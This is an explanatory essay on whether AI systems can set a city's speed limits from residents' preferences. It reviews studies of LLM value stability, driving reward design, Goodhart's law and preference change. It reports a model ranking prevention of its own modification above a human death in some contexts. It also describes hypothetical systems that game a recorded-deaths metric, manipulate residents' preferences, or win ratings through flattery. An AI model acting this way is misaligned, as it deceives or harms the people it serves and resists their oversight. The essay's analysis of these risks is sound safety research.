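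Random variation is unlikely to explain this. In a related experiment, models compared countries on traits such as democracy and life expectancy. For one Llama model, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness setting.

Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. The largest ratio among the five contexts was a median of 2.47 times the smallest, across all pairs of outcomes and not only those involving lives in different regions. When a human life was compared with a large sum of money, the median was 1.89 times.

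The ratio of utilities can change between contexts even when the number of lives that a model would exchange stays the same, so the study's findings don't mean that ten American lives for one Japanese life in one context would become 25 for one in another. Suppose one life has a utility of 1 in the first country and 3.3 in the second, and the utility of *N* lives is ln *N* higher than that of one life. The ratio of utilities for one life is 3.3, and ten lives in the first country are worth one in the second. If the utilities are 2 and 4.3 in another context, the ratio drops to 2.15, but ten lives are still worth one. The number of lives exchanged can also change while the ratio stays the same. The study did not include GPT-4o, so it doesn't directly check the ten-to-one rate.

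Some of the changes don't depend on any scale. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when the task was a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. A council that tested the model in only one of those three contexts would have missed this ranking.

The experiment can't separate a change in what the model prefers from a change in what it expects its user to want. The model could therefore have one underlying ranking and still give different answers, just as a speechwriter can argue for different positions in front of different audiences without changing their mind. This gives the council little reassurance, because the model's recommendation could still depend on the context. If an hour is worth $20, the lower limits cost $13.3 million per death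 avoided. A system that valued a death avoided at $10 million would reject them, but it would recommend them if its valuation rose by the same factor of 1.89 in another context, to $18.9 million.

### Working for a preferred outcome

A model might rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the higher-ranked ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers first asked the models to choose between outcomes within four groups: lives saved by nationality, lives saved by religion, animals saved, and political policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted an average of 94.4% of the others.

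The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The researchers told the models that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. For each task, the researchers compared an entry written for an outcome near the top of that model's own ranking with one written for an outcome near the bottom. A panel of three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

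They also varied other parts of the prompt, to make sure that the judges could detect differences in quality:

| What the first prompt had | What the second prompt had | How often the first entry won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
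| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

Offering the models a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Entries for outcomes with much higher utilities were no better than entries for outcomes with slightly higher ones, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a prompt with no outcome. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays didn't change this. Direct instructions to try hard did improve the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could recognise better work.

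This is good evidence that the rankings don't act as incentives for effort in these tasks. However, the result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised consequence can affect the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, rather than taking them from each model's own ranking, so the effect could come from that training.

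Models that have values might still put the same effort into a task whatever the outcome, just as a good surgeon operates equally carefully on every patient, whatever she thinks of them. But a surgeon who does noticeably better work when told to try harder was not doing her best before. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, in which case they would not have expected better work to save anyone. The study did not cover the most capable models because of their cost.

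The council also has more reason to worry about the system's choices than its effort, because recommending a policy is more like choosing A or B than like writing a better essay. Earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman discuss, found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's ranking could therefore affect which residents a policy protects, even if it doesn't affect how much effort the model puts into helping them.

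### Choosing tasks and naming prices

In most of these experiments, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose between longer and shorter versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. The researchers cut off the professional work after a short stretch, but the models had no way to know this when they chose.

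Preference cycles became rarer as models became more capable, as in the study of 500 outcomes. The models also shared some preferences. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would probably be unwelcome. This avoidance could matter to a council that needs to hear how many deaths its current limits cause.

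The study supports the view that models have stable tendencies in what they do as well as what they say. However, economists can usually learn from revealed preferences because people who choose badly end up worse off, and it isn't clear that a tedious task makes a model worse off. The choices were also between kinds of work, so they don't show at what rate a model would trade some lives for others.

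*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) examined judgements that a model makes on someone else's behalf. The researchers gave six models a description of what a user wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. They also presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

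The same check would work for road safety. Suppose the model estimates that a resident would pay at most $200 a year for a 30 km/h limit on her street and at most $150 for a 40 km/h limit. It should then estimate that, if the 40 limit were free, she would pay at most $50 a year to have the 30 limit instead. If it estimates $120, no single set of dollar values fits all three estimates. Its estimates for lowering the limit from 50 to 40 and from 40 to 30 should also add up to its estimate for lowering it from 50 to 30.

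Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers so that random variation would not count as a contradiction, and still found large disagreements, especially between the two kinds of question. Their test assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the user. This is reasonable for a flight and for risks as small as those in the city, but not for a large risk of death.

This finding bears more directly on premise 4 than the other findings do, because the model's answers are meant to represent a person's preferences instead of its own. It doesn't show whether either kind of answer is accurate, because a model could give perfectly consistent prices that the user would never pay.

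### Broad rankings and close decisions

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model could have a stable broad ranking, in which nuclear war is terrible and saving a life is better than receiving a little money, but make finer comparisons differently depending on the question. Cycles would then be rare among widely spaced outcomes, but a small improvement to an outcome would sometimes lower its win rate, and trade-off rates would change with the context. People may do the same if they construct preferences as they need them.

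Most people couldn't meet the standard of coherence these tests set. Human choices also change with wording, and nobody concludes that people have no values. Both of the studies that counted cycles also found fewer in more capable models. These points support the claim that models have values in the way that people do, with vague and shifting trade-offs, which is weaker than the original claim that their values are coherent. If a model has values in this way, researchers can't fit one utility function and treat the resulting number of American lives per Japanese life as a fixed property of the model.

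The city council needs to know whether avoiding 15 deaths is worth ten million hours, and current models' answers are least stable on comparisons this fine. The broad ranking is less useful to the council, which already knows that fewer deaths are better when nothing else changes.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest changing a model's ranking directly by training it to match the choices of a citizens' assembly. When they trained a small Llama model this way, its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A council could use the same method to replace an unwanted exchange rate between lives. But the assembly in the experiment was simulated, with a larger Llama model playing six citizens for each question. A council would still have to get the preferences from its residents.

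## Writing the preferences down as an objective

Suppose a citizens' assembly in the city agrees on how many hours of travel it is worth giving up to avoid a death. Someone still has to write that agreement into an objective, and premise 5 requires the objective to stay faithful to the agreement when a capable system optimises the objective. Designers can write the objective in three main ways: give each death a weight, give avoiding deaths absolute priority, or cap the risk of death and let the system pursue other aims while the risk stays below the cap.

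### Weights, priorities and caps

The three forms lead to different choices when the council has more than two options, for example if it could also set intermediate speed limits or slow all traffic to walking pace.

| Option | Deaths a year | Extra travel (million hours) | Total cost at 500,000 hours per death (million hours) | Within a cap of 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present limits | 60 | 0 | 30.0 | No |
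| Middle limits | 51 | 3 | 28.5 | No |
| Lower limits | 45 | 10 | 32.5 | Yes |
| Walking pace | 1 | 1,400 | 1,400.5 | Yes |

The last row assumes that residents would still drive 8 billion kilometres a year, but at 5 km/h instead of an average of 40.

Multiplying deaths by a weight converts them into hours, which can be added to the extra travel time. At 500,000 hours per death, the middle limits give the lowest total. At 125,000 hours per death, the rate that the American states accepted, the present limits would give the lowest total.

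An absolute priority makes the system compare deaths first and use hours only to break ties. The system chooses walking pace, and would close the roads if that were an option, because almost any traffic carries some risk of death. No finite weight on deaths has this effect in general, since enough hours will always outweigh a death. An absolute priority violates continuity, so it misrepresents anyone who would accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up $10.

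With a cap of 50 deaths, the system chooses the lower limits because they take the fewest hours of any option under the cap. The cap still implies a trade-off between deaths and hours, since compared with the middle limits, the city gives up seven million hours to avoid six deaths, or about 1.2 million hours per death. With a cap of 51, the system would choose the middle limits instead. The cap also gives the system no reason to reduce deaths further once an option is under it, so the system would reject a policy with 20 deaths that took one hour more than the lower limits.

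All three forms appear in research on self-driving cars. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most driving rewards add up separate terms for aims such as safety, progress and comfort, sometimes with weights that designers tuned by hand. One system instead ranked four goals and gave each a threshold. The review recommends *Rulebooks*, which rank rules by importance and, when a rule must be broken, favor breaking the least important. This removes the weights, but if the top rule is to avoid any risk of death, a car that follows it strictly will stay parked, because driving always carries some risk.

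A ranking can also leave some comparisons open. AIhub describes a proposal by Astrid Rakow and colleagues in which a car's priorities depend on its situation. Safety might always come before comfort. Punctuality might come before saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but not on a leisure trip. Where neither value has priority, the car can leave the decision to its passenger or the fleet's managers. A city system could similarly leave the choice between deaths and hours to the council, but the council would then have to make the decision it had hoped to delegate.

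### Absolute constraints and small risks

Absolute rules are easier to defend when they cover only extreme acts. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that designers should train AI systems never to do certain things, however much good would come of them. Suppose a system concludes that it should kill a million people. Either people would really want this or the system has gone wrong. If designers had thought that a faulty system had a one in a thousand chance of proposing this, and a sound system one in a billion, the proposal should multiply their odds that the system is faulty by a million. A ban on the act would therefore almost always prevent a mistake.

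Barrington gives three other reasons. A ban could stop a system from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into well-being more efficiently. It could also keep a system that learns by trying new actions from ever trying a disastrous one. A system with a duty not to interfere with its off switch would leave the switch alone even if it preferred to keep running, so designers would not have to make it exactly indifferent to being switched off.

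It is hard to decide how much risk should break the rule. Forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would let the system take enormous risks, but forbidding every act that might kill would stop it from driving to a supermarket. Barrington proposes estimating how badly an act would violate the system's duties on average, then rounding the result to the nearest multiple of some number *n*. The expected violation from one drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the system decides whether to go by weighing the ordinary benefits and drawbacks.

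In the city, the choice of *n* determines whether the system must choose the lower speed limits. This example counts each expected traffic death as one unit of violation, although a defender might say that setting a speed limit isn't killing. If *n* is 20, the present limits round to 60 and the lower limits to 40, so the system must choose the lower limits however many hours they add. If *n* is 50, both round to 50 and the system chooses based on hours. If *n* is 100, the present limits round to 100 and the lower limits to zero, so the system must again choose the lower limits. Coarser rounding therefore doesn't reliably make the system more tolerant of risk.

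The result also depends on what counts as one act. At the city's present death rate, a 10 km trip has about a 7.5 in 100 million chance of killing someone, which rounds to zero at any plausible setting. But residents make 800 million such trips a year, and 60 people die. To address this, Barrington suggests rounding more finely as a system's past risks add up. A system that drove every car in the city and was allowed half an expected death a year would have to stop all traffic on 4 January. A much larger allowance would let it keep driving, but that allowance would be a cap someone had to choose, like the one in the table.

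Barrington accepts that his rule violates the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if an act is right whether or not some event happens, it is right when one doesn't know. In his example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Firing the loaded chamber would kill Amber but save many others, while firing an empty one would only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew the chamber was loaded, he would have to not fire, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to fire. But he doesn't know, and under Barrington's rule a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so he should fire for the chance of saving the others.

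This pattern also violates independence, so an expected-utility objective can't produce it. Barrington replies that Ronnie isn't worse off by his own standards, since Ronnie doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes. He suggests training two parts separately, one that looks for the most valuable act and one that vetoes unacceptable risks. This seems reasonable for acts that residents would reject whatever the benefit, such as poisoning the water supply. It is much less useful for speed limits, because someone will probably die under every option on the council's list.

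### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Researchers training self-driving cars have had to choose actual weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, it could compare the reward for a car that stays parked with the reward for one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

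A reward that gives points for progress can easily score a crash above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while staying parked earns none.

A reward function that passes this test may still tolerate far too many crashes. Score staying parked as 0, a finished trip as 1 and a crash as −*C*. If a trip ends in a crash with probability *q*, driving and staying parked have equal scores when

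(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × *C* = 0,

which means that (1 − *q*)/*q* = *C*. At this *indifference point*, the car finishes *C* trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway on average, the distance it covers per crash is

(*C* + 0.5) × the length of a trip.

With 10 km trips and a *C* of 100, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 1,005 km. If the council wanted the car to stay parked unless it could drive 800,000 km per crash, *C* would have to be about 80,000. The city now has one death for every 133 million km of driving, so keeping the car parked unless it could drive at least that far per death would require a penalty for each death equal to about 13 million finished trips.

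Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would have scored driving above not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The low penalties had a practical purpose. A car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They also found that all eight teams that described their process had adjusted rewards until the car behaved acceptably. The resulting numbers therefore reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn, and we can't infer from them how much anyone thought a crash mattered.

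### Driving rewards since then

Several recent rewards still set the penalty for a crash below the reward for arriving. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and takes away 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and takes away 0.75 for a collision. If we count only these terms and assume 10 km trips, the indifference points are as follows:

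| Reward function | *C* | Kilometres per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, hitting a vehicle | 0.4 | 9 |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 0.5 | 10 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.6 | 11 |
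| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 0.75 | 12.5 |

The first two papers' rewards include other terms, such as penalties for jerky driving, which could change these figures. The last paper also lets a simulated car continue after a collision, so a car that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, still more than if it had stayed parked. A car always earns more by avoiding a crash, so one that learns well may crash far less often than it could while still outscoring a parked car. The figures therefore don't imply that the trained cars crash every 10 km. But if crashes are hard to avoid, such a reward gives the car little incentive to stay parked.

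Other work has changed the form of the reward as well as the numbers. Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning system for driving that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for keeping safe distances. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a risk term based on RSS, so that a car loses points for dangerous driving before it hits anything. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many such terms, including penalties for following too closely and small bonuses for each moment without a collision. These bonuses need care because a car can also earn them by staying parked.

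*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches. If the car crashes or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole stretch scores −5 and no later rewards count. Progress earlier in the stretch therefore can't make up for the crash. This removes one cause of the failure that Knox and colleagues found, but over a whole trip, good stretches before the crash could still outweigh the −5.

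*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) varies the weight on avoiding collisions. Each simulated car receives a collision penalty of *k* × (1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *k* is a random number between 0 and 1. At 50 km/h, a car with a *k* of 0.5 loses about 1.2 points in a collision, nearly five times its reward for reaching a waypoint, while a car with a *k* of 0.01 loses a tenth of that reward. The researchers want a varied population of drivers, including reckless ones. Because the model receives *k* as an input, a council could in principle change the trade-off rate after training by choosing a different *k*, without building a new system.

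### Money as the common unit

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the objective in dollars, so that designers can add the terms up instead of hand-tuning a weight for each one. The objective would be the expected change in net profit for everyone a trip affects, with things that have no market price valued at what people would pay for them. A death would count at the value of a statistical life (VSL), alongside the dollar values of fuel, repairs and passengers' time.

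At the US Transportation Department's VSL of $14.2 million, the risk of death on a 10 km trip in the city costs about $1.07. The resident who speeds on his way to work doubles that risk to save two minutes. At $20 an hour, those minutes are worth 67 cents, so a car with this objective would keep to the 50 km/h limit.

Stating the objective in money makes its assumptions visible, so anyone can compare them with the evidence. It also brings in everything disputable about the VSL, including its dependence on income, and it doesn't settle what to measure. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway would then get the same average reward as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second car, but whoever chooses the measure has to notice this first.

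### When the measure becomes the target

Designers often have to replace what they want with something they can measure. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the council tells its system to minimise *recorded* traffic deaths and gives it $10 million a year. Redesigning junctions costs $2 million per death prevented. The system could also pay to divert traffic through private industrial estates, where deaths don't count as traffic deaths. This removes up to ten deaths from the record at $0.5 million each, but the private roads are more dangerous, so twelve people die there for every ten who would have died on public roads. If nobody dies on the private roads at present, the results are:

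| Plan | Recorded deaths | All road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Spend everything on junctions | 55 | 55 |
| Divert traffic first, then spend the rest on junctions | 47.5 | 59.5 |

A system with no information about the private roads would redesign junctions and save five people. A more capable system would find the third plan and improve the record by more than twice as much while saving almost nobody.

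*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes this precise by taking only the options that score above some bar on the measure and examining how the average value of the true goal changes as the bar rises. In the best case that average rises to its maximum, but in the strong version of Goodhart's law it falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the result depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. If very large errors are rare compared with very good outcomes, a high score still suggests a good outcome. As large errors become more common, optimising the measure becomes useless and then harmful.

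Small rewards for useful steps can cause the same trouble. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the system must then wait a very long time before trying again. It can earn more by staying at an intermediate step, where it averages a twentieth of the large reward at every moment. Similarly, a council that rewarded its system slightly for each safety inspection might find it inspecting the same junction over and over.

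### What an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study objectives that omit something people value. Their model describes the world by a set of attributes, such as safety and free time, and more of each is always better for the person. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The objective rewards only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing the objective towards its maximum.

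They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

This isn't always bad, since the gains might be worth the losses. The second result gives conditions under which it must be bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

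They illustrate the pattern with a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 4 each, and diversity and well-being at 5 each, for a total of 18. If the system rewards only revenue and engagement, it can first raise both to 5 without reducing the others, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. It then keeps raising them at the expense of diversity and well-being, until the first two reach about 7.1 each, the other two reach zero, and the total has fallen to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

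The objective "Minimise recorded traffic deaths" omits travel time, injuries, deaths on private roads, deaths after the 30-day cut-off, and everything else the council's money could buy. At first the system might improve dangerous junctions, and most residents would be pleased. Later it would spend the remaining resources on ever smaller reductions in recorded deaths, and take staff from cancer wards to keep crash victims alive past the 30-day cut-off. The theorem's "arbitrarily bad" may not apply literally, because there is a limit to how bad travel time and hospital care can get. The theorem also doesn't cover how soon the harm would begin, or what happens when an objective includes everything but gets the weights wrong.

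One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the system hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This requires a way to detect changes in things that nobody listed. If the objective left out travel time, the remedy would also rule out the lower speed limits, because they make trips longer.

The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. In the worst case this fails too, because a system could do great damage for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once. But if the system never wastes resources, the person can do better by rewarding the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, and updating the list as the world changes. Each step is an improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for the person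 to keep up. The model reaches the best possible outcome when both remedies are used.

If crashes are independent, chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 60 deaths up or down by about eight, so the council might need several years to tell whether a modest change had reduced deaths. It would learn the effect on lost time much sooner.

### Limiting what the system can choose

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more general conclusion about fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They contrast a robot that moves at random, which falls over and harms nobody, with a very capable robot that optimises an arbitrary objective, which may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. For a very capable system to stay above a chosen safety threshold, its objective must contain at least *D*/*α* bits of information about what people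 want. Here *α* is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one specific outcome, and *D* measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary objective would achieve.

Suppose utilities run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves at most 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *α* is one in a billion, the objective needs four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. No council could write that much, but a language model trains on far more text, some of it about what people want.

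The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the system nothing about any other. But real preferences are related, so someone who learns that residents prefer 45 deaths to 60 can guess that they would like 44 even better. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the system would still need an enormous amount of information, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The claim that almost any fixed objective ends in catastrophe depends heavily on whether those other kinds would greatly reduce the information needed.

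They also prove that, under mild conditions, some crude objective improves on the status quo if the system optimises it only gently. The system that knew only about junctions is an example. As remedies, they suggest limiting a system's capabilities and continuing to update its objective.

The council could instead limit the options. If it asks the system only to rank the present, middle and lower limits, deaths and hours may be a good enough objective, because none of those policies diverts traffic onto private roads or empties cancer wards. The same objective becomes dangerous if the system can also invent policies. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for a short list of options that people have checked, but much less plausible for a capable system that can devise its own.

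### Judging how a car drives

People who assess driverless cars can avoid part of this problem by judging the driving instead of the objective. One way is to impose formal rules. Abouelazm and colleagues describe RSS as a layer on top of the software that plans a car's movements. Its rule for following another car, which engineers at Mobileye published in 2017, requires a gap of at least

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*).

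Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car in front, *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* is the most the car might accelerate before reacting, *b* is the braking it can rely on, and *B* is the hardest the car in front might brake. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the reaction time is one second, and *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s², the gap is about 34 metres. A car that keeps this gap will not run into the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. If designers assume that the car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 24 metres and more cars fit on the road. The rule therefore contains a trade-off between safety and time, but engineers can inspect and debate each number.

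The law can set a standard without a formula. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also lets regulators and courts use what people already know about good driving, most of which nobody has written into an objective. But the standard is vague, because careful drivers differ and a car may make mistakes that no careful human would.

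Crash records provide a more direct test. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported on 56.7 million driverless miles. They estimated that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the data run only to January 2025, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

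Deaths are much rarer, so the same record shows little about them. At the US average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have averaged less than one death over that distance, with about an even chance of none. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it beat the average. City streets may also need a different benchmark.

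Performance figures are subject to Goodhart's law too. California required companies to report how often a test car's automated mode switched off or its safety driver took over. Knox and colleagues point out that this figure improves when drivers intervene less readily, but collisions may increase, which is a reason to look at the collision figure as well. Neither figure accounts for how difficult the roads were, so a company could improve both by testing on easy roads.

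These tests work better for a car than for the council's system. A careful and competent driver keeps to the posted limit, whatever it is, so the council can't learn where to set the limit by comparing a car with such drivers.

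## Whether satisfying preferences gives people what they value

Suppose the first five premises hold, so that the system knows what every resident prefers, combines these preferences acceptably and pursues an objective that represents them exactly. Premise 6 is that residents will then get what they value. A person *values* what she thinks is worth caring about, which may include things that never affect her own life. Her *welfare* is how well her life goes for her. Either can differ from what she prefers, so premise 6 is not true by definition.

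AI researchers rarely discuss the difference between what people prefer and what they value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The sample came from papers that cite four influential works, mostly about training with human feedback, so preference-based research is probably overrepresented.

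### Where preference, welfare and value come apart

Economists often treat preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare. Li (2026) describes how AI developers came to rely on a similar idea in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Li also reports two standard criticisms of the idea, that preferences can rest on false beliefs and that people can adapt their preferences to bad circumstances.

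Suppose a cyclist rides to work on the main road because he falsely believes the side streets are more dangerous, when the main road is three times as likely to kill him. A system that closed the side streets to bicycles would give him the route he prefers and leave him in more danger. A defender of premise 6 can reply that the cyclist is mistaken only about the route, not about the outcome he prefers, which is to arrive alive. But people also make mistakes about outcomes. A driver might oppose the lower speed limits because she expects ten extra hours of travel a year to make her miserable, and then hardly notice them.

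The economist Amartya Sen raised the problem of adapted preferences. For example, a woman who has lived for thirty years beside a six-lane road with no crossing may have stopped walking to the park long ago and may say she has no use for a crossing now. She might give up only one hour a year for a safety improvement that someone in a quiet district would give up ten hours for. If the system builds crossings where residents would give up the most for them, it will build them in the quiet district. Telling her the risks wouldn't help, because she may know them better than anyone. Adapting isn't always bad. Someone who moves to a village and loses interest in nightclubs has adapted too, but he doesn't need help. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do, such as cross their own street, as well as what they want.

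Other preferences are about people whose lives the person doesn't share. A resident who is about to emigrate may want the city to lower its limits after she leaves. If it does and she never hears about it, she gets what she wanted, but her life goes no better. Such preferences can also be hostile. Suppose 900,000 residents dislike the sight of cyclists, and each would accept an extra risk of death of 1 in a million to keep them off the main roads. The 100,000 cyclists would each accept 8 in a million to stay on them. If everyone's preferences count equally on the earlier scale from 0 (death) to 1, the dislike adds up to 0.9 and the cyclists' loss to 0.8, so the system bans cyclists from the main roads.

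Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish *welfare preferences*, which concern only a person's own life, from judgements about what is best overall. Counting only welfare preferences would exclude the hostility to cyclists, but also a father's wish for his daughter to get home safely.

Finally, some claims don't seem to depend on preferences. Suppose a baby's parents push her to nursery along a road where cars travel at 80 km/h. Everyone in the street, including her parents, likes the fast road, and she has no opinion about speed limits. She still seems to have a claim against the council for exposing her to that danger. The system could count the preferences she will have as an adult, but her claim would be just as strong if she grew up to love fast roads.

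### The defence of informed preferences

A natural response is to satisfy the preferences residents would have if they knew the relevant facts. The main argument for using these preferences is that they are the least paternalistic guide available. If the system sets aside what a resident wants, someone else has to decide what is good for her, and she usually knows more about her own life than they do. Using her informed preferences corrects her factual mistakes while still letting her choose her own goals.

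This argument is strong when the risk is her own. A resident who knows the figures and still cycles without a helmet may be making a mistake, but she is entitled to make it. The argument is much weaker for speed limits, because most of the dispute is about risks that people impose on each other, and stopping a driver from endangering a baby isn't paternalistic.

It is also unclear what counts as being informed. Suppose a resident would give up seven hours a year for the lower limits after seeing the risks drawn as dots, fourteen after watching a film about a bereaved family, and five after meeting a nurse who would get home too late to put her children to bed. The lower limits would take ten hours a year, so she would accept them only after the film, even though everything she learned was true. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that every method of correcting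 preferences needs a value judgement from outside the preferences, for instance about which information should count or which conditions distort a choice. Choosing what to ask also requires such judgements, because nobody can ask about every possible pair of outcomes.

A defender of informed preferences can admit all this and reply that the outside judgements are minor, since most people would accept a rule that the system must show residents accurate figures and the best case on each side. That seems right, but using informed preferences as a guide then still depends on some prior agreement about how to treat people.

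### Preferences that the system changes

A system could also change the residents' preferences, which have been fixed in the discussion so far. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on a mental state that the system's actions can alter. The same moment can then get a different score under each of the person's reward functions, so the designers have to choose which one to use.

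Suppose the city's residents now consider a death as bad as a million lost hours. By that standard the present limits cost the equivalent of 60 million hours a year, and the lower limits cost 55 million (45 million for the deaths and ten million for the travel). The system has a third option. It can keep the present limits and spend the first year persuading residents that road deaths are an unavoidable part of life. After that, they consider a death only as bad as 100,000 lost hours, and the same 60 deaths cost six million. The totals, in millions of hours, depend on whose preferences the system uses:

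| Preferences that do the scoring | Lower limits, 1 year | Campaign, 1 year | Lower limits, 10 years | Campaign, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those residents start with | 55 | 60 | 550 | 600 |
| Those they have at the time | 55 | 60 | 550 | 114 |
| Those they end with | 55 | 6 | 550 | 60 |

If the system scores each year by residents' preferences at the time, the campaign loses over one year but wins easily over ten, even though 150 more people die. Scoring every year by the final preferences is worse, because the campaign wins even over a single year. In both cases the system improves its score by making residents care less about deaths.

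Carroll and colleagues compare the rule in the second row to recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period. They compare the rule in the third row to how language models are usually trained, because people rate a response after reading it, so the model can get a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

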